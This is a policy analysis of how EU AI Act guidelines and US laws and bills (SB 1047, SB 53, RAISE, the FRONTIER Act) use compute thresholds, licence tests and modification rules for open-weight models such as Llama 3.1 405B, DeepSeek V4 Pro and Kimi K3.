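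The exception for public data favours fully open developers. The institute behind K2-Horizon published its synthetic data, so it can leave out the computation used to generate that data. A developer that kept the same data private would have to include that computation.

The rule on teacher models also largely settles how to count Llama 4 Maverick. The computation it shared with Behemoth's training doesn't count, so it stays well below 10^25 FLOP. The rule is generous for a threshold meant to identify capable models, because a distilled model can gain much of its ability from computation its developer doesn't have to count.

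Some companies wanted the Commission not to count any of the computation used to generate synthetic data. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training data and cannot isolate the computation behind the part they use. The guidelines avoid the need to isolate it by counting the computation for every sample generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count, because it needed them to find the 10. Developers still have to keep records of how much data they generated.

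The Commission lets developers estimate training compute from either the hardware or the model's design, using any method they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. An operation counts the same whether the chip performs it in a 16-bit format or a faster 4-bit one.

### Notification and rebuttal

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP or learning that it will. Because developers allocate chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts, and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. If the estimate is lower, they must keep monitoring the total for as long as they develop the model. In the notification, the developer states the compute to two significant figures and explains the calculation.

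The developer can argue in its notification that the model should be exempt, but must supply evidence. The best argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the developer can support with benchmark results or, before training ends, with forecasts. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It will not exempt a model because of its safeguards, since a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. All the duties apply while the Commission decides.

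The models that count as "most advanced" change as new ones are released, and the Commission does not say how far behind them a model must be. The comparison should help open developers, whose best models usually trail closed ones by several months. But a developer that notifies early has to predict both how its own model will perform and what its competitors will have released by then.

### What the exemption removes

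The table shows the main duties for ordinary general-purpose models and systemic-risk models:

| Duty | Ordinary model, other licence | Ordinary model, free and open-source licence | Systemic-risk model, any licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the AI Office (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model (Article 53) | Yes | No | Yes |
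| Have a policy for complying with copyright law (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data (Article 53) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere (Article 54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission (Article 52) | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

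A separate exclusion covers models that developers use only for research or prototyping before placing them on the market. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face, explains both routes.

The Act gives two reasons for the open-source exemption. Open models can contribute to research, innovation and economic growth, and developers who publish the weights, the architecture and instructions for use are already transparent. The evidence for the second reason is mixed. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba scored lower on average than closed developers on the transparency index by Wan and colleagues. The Commission acknowledges that an open release may reveal little about the training data, which is why the copyright policy and the data summary remain compulsory.

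The exemption makes more sense for information that people can read from the released files, such as the number of layers, than for information about the training process, which the files do not show. An exempt developer does not have to keep the technical documentation that the AI Office could otherwise use to check whether a model had passed 10^25 FLOP.

The Act applies the same systemic-risk threshold and duties to open and closed models. This is a middle position between people who want stricter limits for open models, such as Tse and colleagues, and people who want to exempt them for the sake of research and competition.

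Developers must keep assessing and reducing systemic risk throughout a model's life, but the developer of an open model cannot correct copies that people already have, so it has to do much more of this work before release. The Commission counts theft of a model's parameters as a serious incident, but cybersecurity measures to prevent it have little purpose once anyone can download the parameters.

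### When is a licence free and open source?

To qualify for the exemption, a licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The developer must also publish the weights and enough information about the architecture and use of the model for people to exercise those rights. The Commission rejects licences that:

- allow only research or non-commercial use
- forbid people to redistribute the model
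- require an extra licence above a certain number of users
- require a separate commercial licence for particular uses

A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share modified versions on similar terms. It may also forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly target particular groups. Developers may verify who downloads a model, but they may not unfairly discriminate by country.

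This test is looser than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which requires training code, detailed information about the data, and the freedom to use the system for any purpose. A model with published weights and a suitable licence can qualify for the EU exemption without meeting that definition. The Commission's test suits developers who want to ban dangerous uses, but it weakens the link between the exemption and the transparency meant to justify it.

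Developers can still sell optional support or a premium version without disqualifying a model, as long as people can use the open version freely. A model is disqualified if the developer offers it only through its own paid website, or if advertising on that site supports free access. The Commission also treats collecting users' personal data as payment, unless the developer needs the data purely for security.

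### When someone modifies the model

The Commission treats all training by the original developer, from the start of pre-training onward, as part of the same model, so the compute adds to one total. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, therefore counts as K3.

Someone who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a guide, the Commission counts a change as significant if it took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For an ordinary model, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the extra training data. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the modified version is one too, and its provider takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

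Few modifications use close to a third of the original model's training compute. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen2.5 models, it used about 4 billion tokens of examples. One pass through them takes about 0.02 per cent of the compute needed to pre-train the same model on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba used for its largest Qwen2.5 model. The Commission accepts that few modifiers will pass the limit for now but expects more to do so as modifiers use more compute.

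The rule protects small companies and hobbyists, who could not realistically carry out a systemic-risk assessment every time they adapted a model. It also excludes some of the most worrying changes, because removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. The Commission justifies the one-third limit partly by saying that original developers cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. That suggests developers should anticipate smaller modifications, including the removal of safeguards, in their own risk assessments, although the Commission does not say so directly in the guidelines.

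If modifiers cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, they instead use a third of the relevant threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other. A modifier could therefore face a limit 100 times lower when the original is not a systemic-risk model.

### Deadlines and penalties

The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers who placed a model on the EU market before the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They do not have to retrain such a model or remove the effects of training data from it if that is impossible or disproportionately difficult, but they must explain what they could not do.

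Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require safety measures and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to recall a model, but recalling an open-weight model could do little more than close the official download page.

Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission expects companies that don't follow the code to explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to test their models.

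### The rules applied to three models

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 1.0–1.25 × 10^25 | Probably 2–2.5 × 10^25 |
| Licence | Meta's own | MIT | Moonshot's own |
| Meets the Commission's licence test | No | Yes | No |
| Weights published | July 2024 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
| Developer must comply | By 2 August 2027 | From release | From release |
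| Limit for modifiers (FLOP) | 1.3 × 10^25 | About 3.3–4.2 × 10^24 | Probably 6.7–8.3 × 10^24 |

#### Llama 3.1 405B

Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above the threshold, so Meta could not use the exemption even if its licence passed the Commission's test. Meta's *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024) also fails that test. It requires any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out to ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. Companies that passed that number later do not need permission. The clause excludes very few companies, but the Commission specifically lists extra licensing above a user limit as a reason to reject a licence.

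Some of Meta's other terms are easier to defend. The requirement to display "Built with Llama" is a form of attribution, and the ban on developing weapons could count as a safety restriction. But the licence also forbids spam and all military use, and Meta would have to show that such broad bans are proportionate. Users of Meta's official download page, *Llama-3.1-405B* (2024), must also share their contact information, which Meta may process and share under its general privacy policy. The Commission would treat this information as payment unless Meta uses it only for security.

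Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and has until August 2027 to comply. By then it should have a strong argument for rebutting the presumption that the model poses systemic risk. The model scored 22 points below GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 is no longer among the best models. If the Commission agreed, the 405B would become an ordinary general-purpose model, and its licence would start to matter. Developers with a qualifying licence can skip the technical documentation, but Meta's licence doesn't qualify, so Meta would still have to provide it.

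The data summary would be useful in either case, because the European Open Source AI Index, which rates models on their openness, found no datasheet describing what Meta trained the model on.

People who modify the 405B have less time to comply than Meta. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) concludes that the rules seem to apply to anyone who has significantly changed an older model since August 2025. But to reach the one-third limit, a modifier would have to train the 405B on about 5.2 trillion more tokens, which would take more compute than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4 Pro.

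#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

Nvidia's documentation for V4 Pro lists the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. These terms satisfy the Commission's test. DeepSeek also sells access to the model, but it still passes because anyone can download the weights and run them elsewhere.

DeepSeek's duties therefore depend almost entirely on its total training compute, and pre-training alone took almost exactly the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Below the threshold, DeepSeek would need only a copyright policy and a summary of its training data, while above it every duty for systemic-risk models applies.

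The guidelines help with one question about post-training, how to count the specialist models that DeepSeek trained and then combined. DeepSeek's model card says it combined them by distillation, so they appear to be teacher models whose training DeepSeek can leave out. Training the final model still counts. DeepSeek used on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes answers and learns from the teachers' assessments of them, so generating those answers should count too. The 1.25 × 10^25 estimate includes the specialists, so it looks too high for legal purposes, but the total is still probably just over the threshold.

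The permitted 30 per cent margin of error is much wider than the gap between the threshold and the 6ND estimate for pre-training, 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. With that margin, the estimate covers 6.8 × 10^24 to 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek could have started with an honest estimate on either side of the threshold, although it had to update that estimate as it trained the model further. If it did notify the Commission, it could argue both that V4 Pro barely exceeded the threshold and that closed models were months ahead.

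DeepSeek seems to have had the Act in mind when it wrote its document on V4, which is separate from the technical report. The document has sections on model data and on the "technical means required for the model to be integrated", a phrase that closely matches the Commission's guidelines. Publishing it does not show whether DeepSeek thinks V4 is above the threshold.

#### Kimi K3

Moonshot's licence, on the *Kimi K3* download page, grants the same broad permissions as the MIT licence but adds two conditions for large companies. A company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have had more than $20 million in total revenue, from K3 or any other source, over any 12 months. Companies must also display the name "Kimi K3" in any product that uses the model and has more than 100 million monthly users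 or $20 million in monthly revenue. Neither condition applies to purely internal use or to people who use K3 through Moonshot or its certified partners.

Requiring a separate agreement fails the Commission's test. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* calls the $20 million limit "comically low" and says almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. The licence does not state a price, but the newsletter Exploring ChatGPT cites a Reuters report that Moonshot wants up to 30 per cent of revenue in some agreements. Charging companies above a certain size is one of the Commission's examples of monetisation.

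Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the licence for the earlier Kimi K2 added only the display condition to the MIT terms. That condition may well have passed as attribution. Moonshot consistently calls K3 open-weight rather than open source.

K3 very probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, so its licence is irrelevant unless Moonshot successfully argues for an exception. Its case would be weaker than Meta's or DeepSeek's, because K3 was only about three months behind the best closed models when it came out and its training compute is probably at least twice the threshold. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July 2026, six days before the Commission could start issuing fines. As a Chinese company, it also needs a representative in the EU.

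The one-third rule is hard to apply to K3 because its token count is unknown. If K3 is a systemic-risk model, anyone who modifies it and cannot estimate its original compute becomes a provider after training it on about 5.3 trillion tokens. If Moonshot persuaded the Commission that K3 was an ordinary model, the limit would fall to about 53 billion tokens, which a well-funded company could plausibly use for fine-tuning.

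## How do US compute thresholds treat open models?

Most American laws and proposals with a compute threshold set it at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's figure, and apply it to open and closed models alike, but a January 2025 export rule controlled only closed weights. No open-weight model is known to have reached 10^26 FLOP, so these thresholds matter mainly for future open releases. Llama 3.1 405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about two-fifths of the threshold.

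| Measure | Compute threshold (FLOP) | Main duty | Open weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Report training plans, security and test results | Covered | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule | 10^26, or the compute of the largest open-weight model if higher | Obtain a licence to export weights | Exempt | Withdrawn May 2025 |
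| SB 1047 (California) | 10^26 and a training cost above $100 million | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Covered | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Publish safety information and report incidents | Covered | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 10^26 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Covered | Takes effect January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 | Publish safety information, with outside reviews for the largest developers | Covered | In a House committee in September 2026 |

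### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which directed the Department of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that posed a serious security risk, or that someone could easily modify to pose one.

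The department was supposed to define which models and computing clusters the duty covered. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Because integer operations counted, a developer could not stay under the threshold by switching number formats. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

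The order required companies to report their training plans, who owned and held the model's weights, how they protected those weights, and how the model did in red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for dangerous behaviour. Open-weight developers had no exemption. A model counted as dual-use even if its developer had added safeguards against the dangerous uses, which makes sense for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. But the order only required reporting, so a company could tell the government about worrying test results and still publish the weights.

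Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report them too. At 40 per cent utilisation, such a cluster would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for reporting a model. The government would therefore have known which companies could pass that threshold within about a month, whether or not they planned to release the weights.

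The order also directed the department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report large training runs by foreign customers. The government could then have learned about a foreign open-weight model before its release, if the developer trained it on an American company's cloud.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Federal testing has been voluntary since then. Scientific American's *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* describes a later order in which Trump asks companies to share new models up to 30 days before release.

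### The NTIA's advice

Biden's order also gave the Department of Commerce 270 days to study models whose weights are widely available. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the result on 30 July 2024, a week after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compares three policies: restricting open weights, monitoring them while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency chose monitoring. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advises the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to collect and evaluate evidence of risk and act on what it finds. NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later.

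In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) limited its recommendation against restrictions to "currently available systems". Opponents of restrictions on 2026 models can cite the agency's reasoning about benefits, but it did not assess those models.

Monitoring may also come too late, as NTIA acknowledged, because evidence that would justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released models with the dangerous capability. The approach works better if the capability appears first in a closed model, since the government then has some time before an open-weight model catches up. But most recent measurements put that lag at three to seven months, and the NTIA study alone took nine months. The government would have to work faster than that to keep restriction a usable option.

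### The AI diffusion rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on exports of AI chips and models. The rule created a new category for model weights, called 4E091. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes it as covering closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Weights freely available to the public were exempt, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

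According to *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy in the AGORA database of AI laws, the rule covered weights produced abroad, even by non-American companies, if they met the definition of 4E091 and came from a data centre using certain controlled chips. The weights remained controlled after fine-tuning or compression. Exporters could send weights without a licence to companies based in approved countries if the recipient stored them in a facility that met security requirements.

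Because the rule exempted open weights, a company with a closed model above the limit might need a licence to store its weights in a data centre in India, but it could post the same weights on a public website for anyone to download. The rule protected closed weights from theft or transfer but did not stop the company from publishing them. The exemption was legally conventional, since export law generally does not restrict published information.

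BIS also tied the limit to the largest open-weight model. Controlling a closed model makes little sense if anyone can download something just as powerful, so a closed model needed a licence only if its training compute exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and that of the largest published model:

limit = the larger of 10^26 and the compute of the largest open-weight model

The limit stayed at 10^26 FLOP with Llama 3.1 405B as the largest open-weight model. If xAI had published Grok-3's weights when it launched the model in February 2025, the limit would have risen to 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok-3. A closed model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the estimate for Claude Opus 4, would then have needed no export licence.

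This was an attempt to write the idea of marginal risk into law, using compute as a proxy for capability. A large but inefficient open-weight model could therefore have exempted much better closed models from control. One company's decision to publish its model's weights would also have changed the rules for all its competitors. Exporters might have disagreed about where the limit was, because outsiders often cannot determine an open-weight model's token count.

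None of this happened. BIS gave exporters until 15 May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, a bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024, set off a fierce dispute over compute thresholds and open models. In its final form, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of computing that cost over $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut a model down and to take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties.

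Open-source developers objected to both duties. A developer who publishes weights cannot switch off copies on other people's computers, so a broad duty to shut models down would have made open release impossible for models above the threshold. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford University, argued in August 2024 that a "kill switch" would also discourage people from building on open models, since they could not be sure the models would stay available.

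The other objection concerned derivative models, which are modified versions of a released model. Developers feared being held responsible for harm caused by versions that strangers had made. They compared this to blaming the maker of a general-purpose tool for every misuse. Supporters of the bill replied that removing safeguards is cheap and predictable, so a company releasing a very powerful model should take that risk into account.

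Wiener amended the bill several times that summer. He limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, which answered the objection about downloaded copies. He also shifted responsibility for a modified model to whoever fine-tuned it, and treated it as a new covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

That second change gave open developers limited relief. Fine-tuning a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take almost four-fifths as much compute as training Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. Nearly all modified versions would have used less than that, so the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm from them. For a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP, the threshold was close to the one-third rule that the European Commission adopted a year later. But the Commission's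 rule mainly determines when the modifier takes on duties, whereas SB 1047 expressly required the original developer to guard against harm from derivatives.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their cost and size. He argued that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and would have applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions.

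Newsom's veto message did not mention open-source models, so it is not evidence that he accepted their developers' objections. Its point about small models is a serious criticism of any compute threshold, but it did not stop him from signing a law a year later with the same 10^26 threshold and much lighter duties.

Congress may have to settle the shutdown question again. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. These measures could include stopping people from using a system, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). For an open-weight model, this duty is workable only if it covers the developer's own service and not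 every downloaded copy, the limit Wiener eventually accepted.

### The state laws that followed

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025. It is mainly a transparency law. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. SB 53 has no general duty to prevent harm from derivatives and no shutdown duty, so it avoids both main objections to SB 1047.

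SB 53 does not exempt open-weight models. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing the weights. A developer's framework has to describe how the developer secures its unreleased weights, but it does not have to cover published weights, which anyone can download.

The compute counted toward the threshold includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company trained Llama 3.1 405B with another 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be about 1.08 × 10^26, just over the threshold. But SB 53 treats someone as a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, enough compute to cross the threshold themselves. The company used only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it seems to have no duties under the law. Meta would have none either, because its own model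 stayed below the threshold.

Critics of SB 1047 worried that an original developer might be held responsible for other people's modifications. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because a modified model can pass the threshold without anyone being responsible for it. Few such models are likely for now, since the extra training would cost tens of millions of dollars, but cheaper chips could make them more common.

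A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This test exempts most universities, non-profit laboratories and young companies from the framework requirement. The Allen Institute for AI, for example, would probably have only the basic duties even if it trained an OLMo model past 10^26 FLOP. Meta is well above the limit because all of its revenue counts, including advertising. The rule is easy to apply, but revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is, since an open-weight model from a company with few customers can spread as widely as one from Meta.

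New York's RAISE Act was broader when the state legislature passed it in June 2025. That version set thresholds of 10^26 FLOP and a cost of $100 million, but it also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation took more than $5 million of computing. Because such models could have used far less than 10^26 FLOP, this provision would have partly closed the gap that distillation leaves in compute thresholds.

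Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law largely adopts California's definitions, including the threshold, the way of counting fine-tuning and the $500 million revenue test. Like California's law, it has no general exemption for open-weight models. The biggest practical difference is that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. For an open-weight developer, both deadlines depend on learning of the incident.

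Illinois also has a frontier-safety law, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* of the federal FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) groups SB 315 with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as closely related statutes that the bill is meant to override.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as SB 53 but adds spending tests to divide developers into three tiers. The bill counts revenue and spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates.

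| Developer | Revenue | AI development spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large frontier | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also have a government-licensed organisation assess its safety measures at least every six months |

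A developer must pass both financial tests to enter a higher tier. The spending test is meant to protect smaller companies. Representative Scott Franklin, who supports the bill, says in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, that it lets small innovators build new technology instead of dealing with red tape.

The federal and state tests would classify some companies differently. A start-up that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not in California, while a company with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $300 million on AI would be large only in California. The federal approach is better at identifying serious developers, because many of them spend heavily long before they earn much.

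The $1 billion line would still leave out some well-known open-weight developers. At the rates the companies disclosed for 2024 and 2025, three years of research compute would cost MiniMax about $420 million and Z.ai about $650 million. Salaries, data and Z.ai's own hardware would add to those totals, and both companies may be spending more now, but they were probably below the line in 2025. Either company might therefore have only the lowest tier's duties, even if it trained a model past 10^26 FLOP.

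#### Duties when a developer publishes weights

The bill has no exemption for open-weight models. As in SB 53, deployment includes making a model available for others to modify and copy. The bill lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that had sold access to a closed model for a year, as xAI did with Grok-2, might therefore need to publish a second report before or when it released the weights. This rule is useful because testing the closed service shows little about what people could do with the model after removing its safeguards.

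Most of the reporting happens at or before release, and a frontier developer could satisfy the rules by publishing a report on the same day as the weights. The report would help people decide whether to use the model, but it would give the government no time to respond unless the developer was also under outside review.

The bill's definition of a serious incident fits open models badly. It includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights, which for a closed model means something like a break-in. It might also cover a user who removes an open-weight model's safeguards in breach of the licence, a case the bill does not address. If so, a developer with a strict licence could have to report many more incidents than one that allows any modification, although the risk is the same.

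It is also unclear how much existing open models count when judging a new one. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get from a source other than a foundation model, so a developer could not defend its model by pointing to an older open model that gives the same answer. But the weapons part of the definition covers only help that "is not publicly available", and a developer could argue that help from a downloadable model is public. The two readings set very different baselines for marginal risk, and a regulator or court would have to choose between them.

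#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new evidence.

An order could apply to particular ways of providing access, so the Secretary could let a company keep selling a model through a paid interface but forbid it to publish the weights. This would give the government the kind of power that the NTIA wanted to keep in reserve, but only in emergencies and only above 10^26 FLOP.

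An order would be much weaker after the weights were published. It would automatically apply to modified versions of the model, whether fine-tuned, compressed or merged, and to new models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knew about the order and were working with them. It would seem not to bind someone who had already downloaded the weights and was running them independently.

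#### A threshold that can only rise

The new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise them, but not lower them. The review would consider, among other factors, progress in algorithms and hardware. That progress can justify a higher threshold if it makes large training runs common and harmless, but it can also justify a lower one because equally capable models need less compute. Congress would have to pass another law to cover any of these models that fell below 10^26 FLOP.

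States could not fill that gap, because the bill would prevent them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. This part of the bill refers to AI models in general, not just those above 10^26 FLOP, so a state could not adopt the EU's 10^25 threshold for such duties, even for open-weight models that the federal rules did not cover. States could still pass laws to protect children and regulate how businesses and other users apply AI, as long as those laws did not impose duties on developers.

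The House has referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing in November and said Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December.

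The Senate may prefer something stricter. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a separate Senate proposal that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models for testing by the Department of Energy before release. For open-weight developers, required testing before release would be a much bigger change than the FRONTIER Act's reports, because the government could still keep the weights from becoming public at that point.

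## How has rivalry between the United States and China shaped policy on open weights?

Both governments promoted open-weight models in 2026 but also considered limiting them. The United States left them out of its voluntary testing programme but discussed ways to discourage the use of Chinese ones. In October, China, whose companies publish most of the largest models, proposed export controls that would cover the weights of its most advanced ones.

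### Why most of the largest releases are Chinese

In almost every month of 2026, the largest Chinese open release had more parameters than the largest American one, according to *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank. The biggest is Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. China clearly leads in model size, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B probably still ranks first in training compute.

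Publishing weights helps a little-known company win customers abroad. Chinese developers gave up revenue by publishing theirs but gained trust, brand recognition and users around the world, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A foreign company unwilling to send its data to China can run the model on its own servers. Chinese licences also tend to be more permissive than American ones. Among releases with more than 20 billion parameters, 81 per cent of Chinese models and 29 per cent of American ones use the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence, both of which allow commercial use with few conditions.

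Price matters too. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report which found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American requests on the marketplace OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily, so they may use open models more than other companies do, but its records also leave out everyone who runs a model on their own hardware.

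A shortage of chips gives Chinese companies another reason to publish their models' weights. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* reports that after K3's launch, Moonshot ran out of computing capacity to serve the model and put new subscribers on a waiting list. Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. Moonshot can still earn money when they do, because its licence requires larger hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

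The shortage also helps explain why these models have so many parameters. ChinaTalk notes that laboratories short of compute often choose mixture-of-experts designs.

The Chinese state also encourages open release. The day after K3's launch, President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Manhattan Institute attributes part of China's lead to subsidies and other state policies. The effect of these policies is hard to judge, since the companies had good commercial reasons to publish anyway.

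### Which chips trained Kimi K3?

On 22 July 2026, six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking American export controls. He wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, including the GB300, to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable.

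Kratsios published no evidence, according to Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026). Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment at the time. Of the two things he alleged about chips, buying the servers would have broken the rules, but renting time on chips in another country was generally legal in July.

Journalists have since reported several possible sources of chips:

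| Reported source | Chips | Evidence | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own servers, and chips in Thailand | GB300s, number unknown | Kratsios's statement | None from Moonshot or Nvidia at the time |
| Two companies with data centres in China | Blackwell chips, number unknown | Unnamed people who spoke to The Information | — |
| Alibaba's cloud | About 20,000 Nvidia chips | Unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg | Alibaba denies that they are H200s but not that the deal exists |
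| Lingmeixin, a Beijing company | 32 servers with B300s | Financing documents seen by Bloomberg | Moonshot disputes the documents |

The Alibaba deal is the largest whose size has been reported. The Next Web reports that Moonshot trained K3 on the chips from this deal, and that several sources identified them as H200s, from Nvidia's older Hopper generation. Bloomberg's article in The Straits Times, *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, describes the chips only as a substantial part of the capacity that Moonshot uses for its Kimi models. Nobody has said publicly where the chips are. Alibaba is one of Moonshot's main investors, although K3 now beats Alibaba's own Qwen models on important benchmarks.

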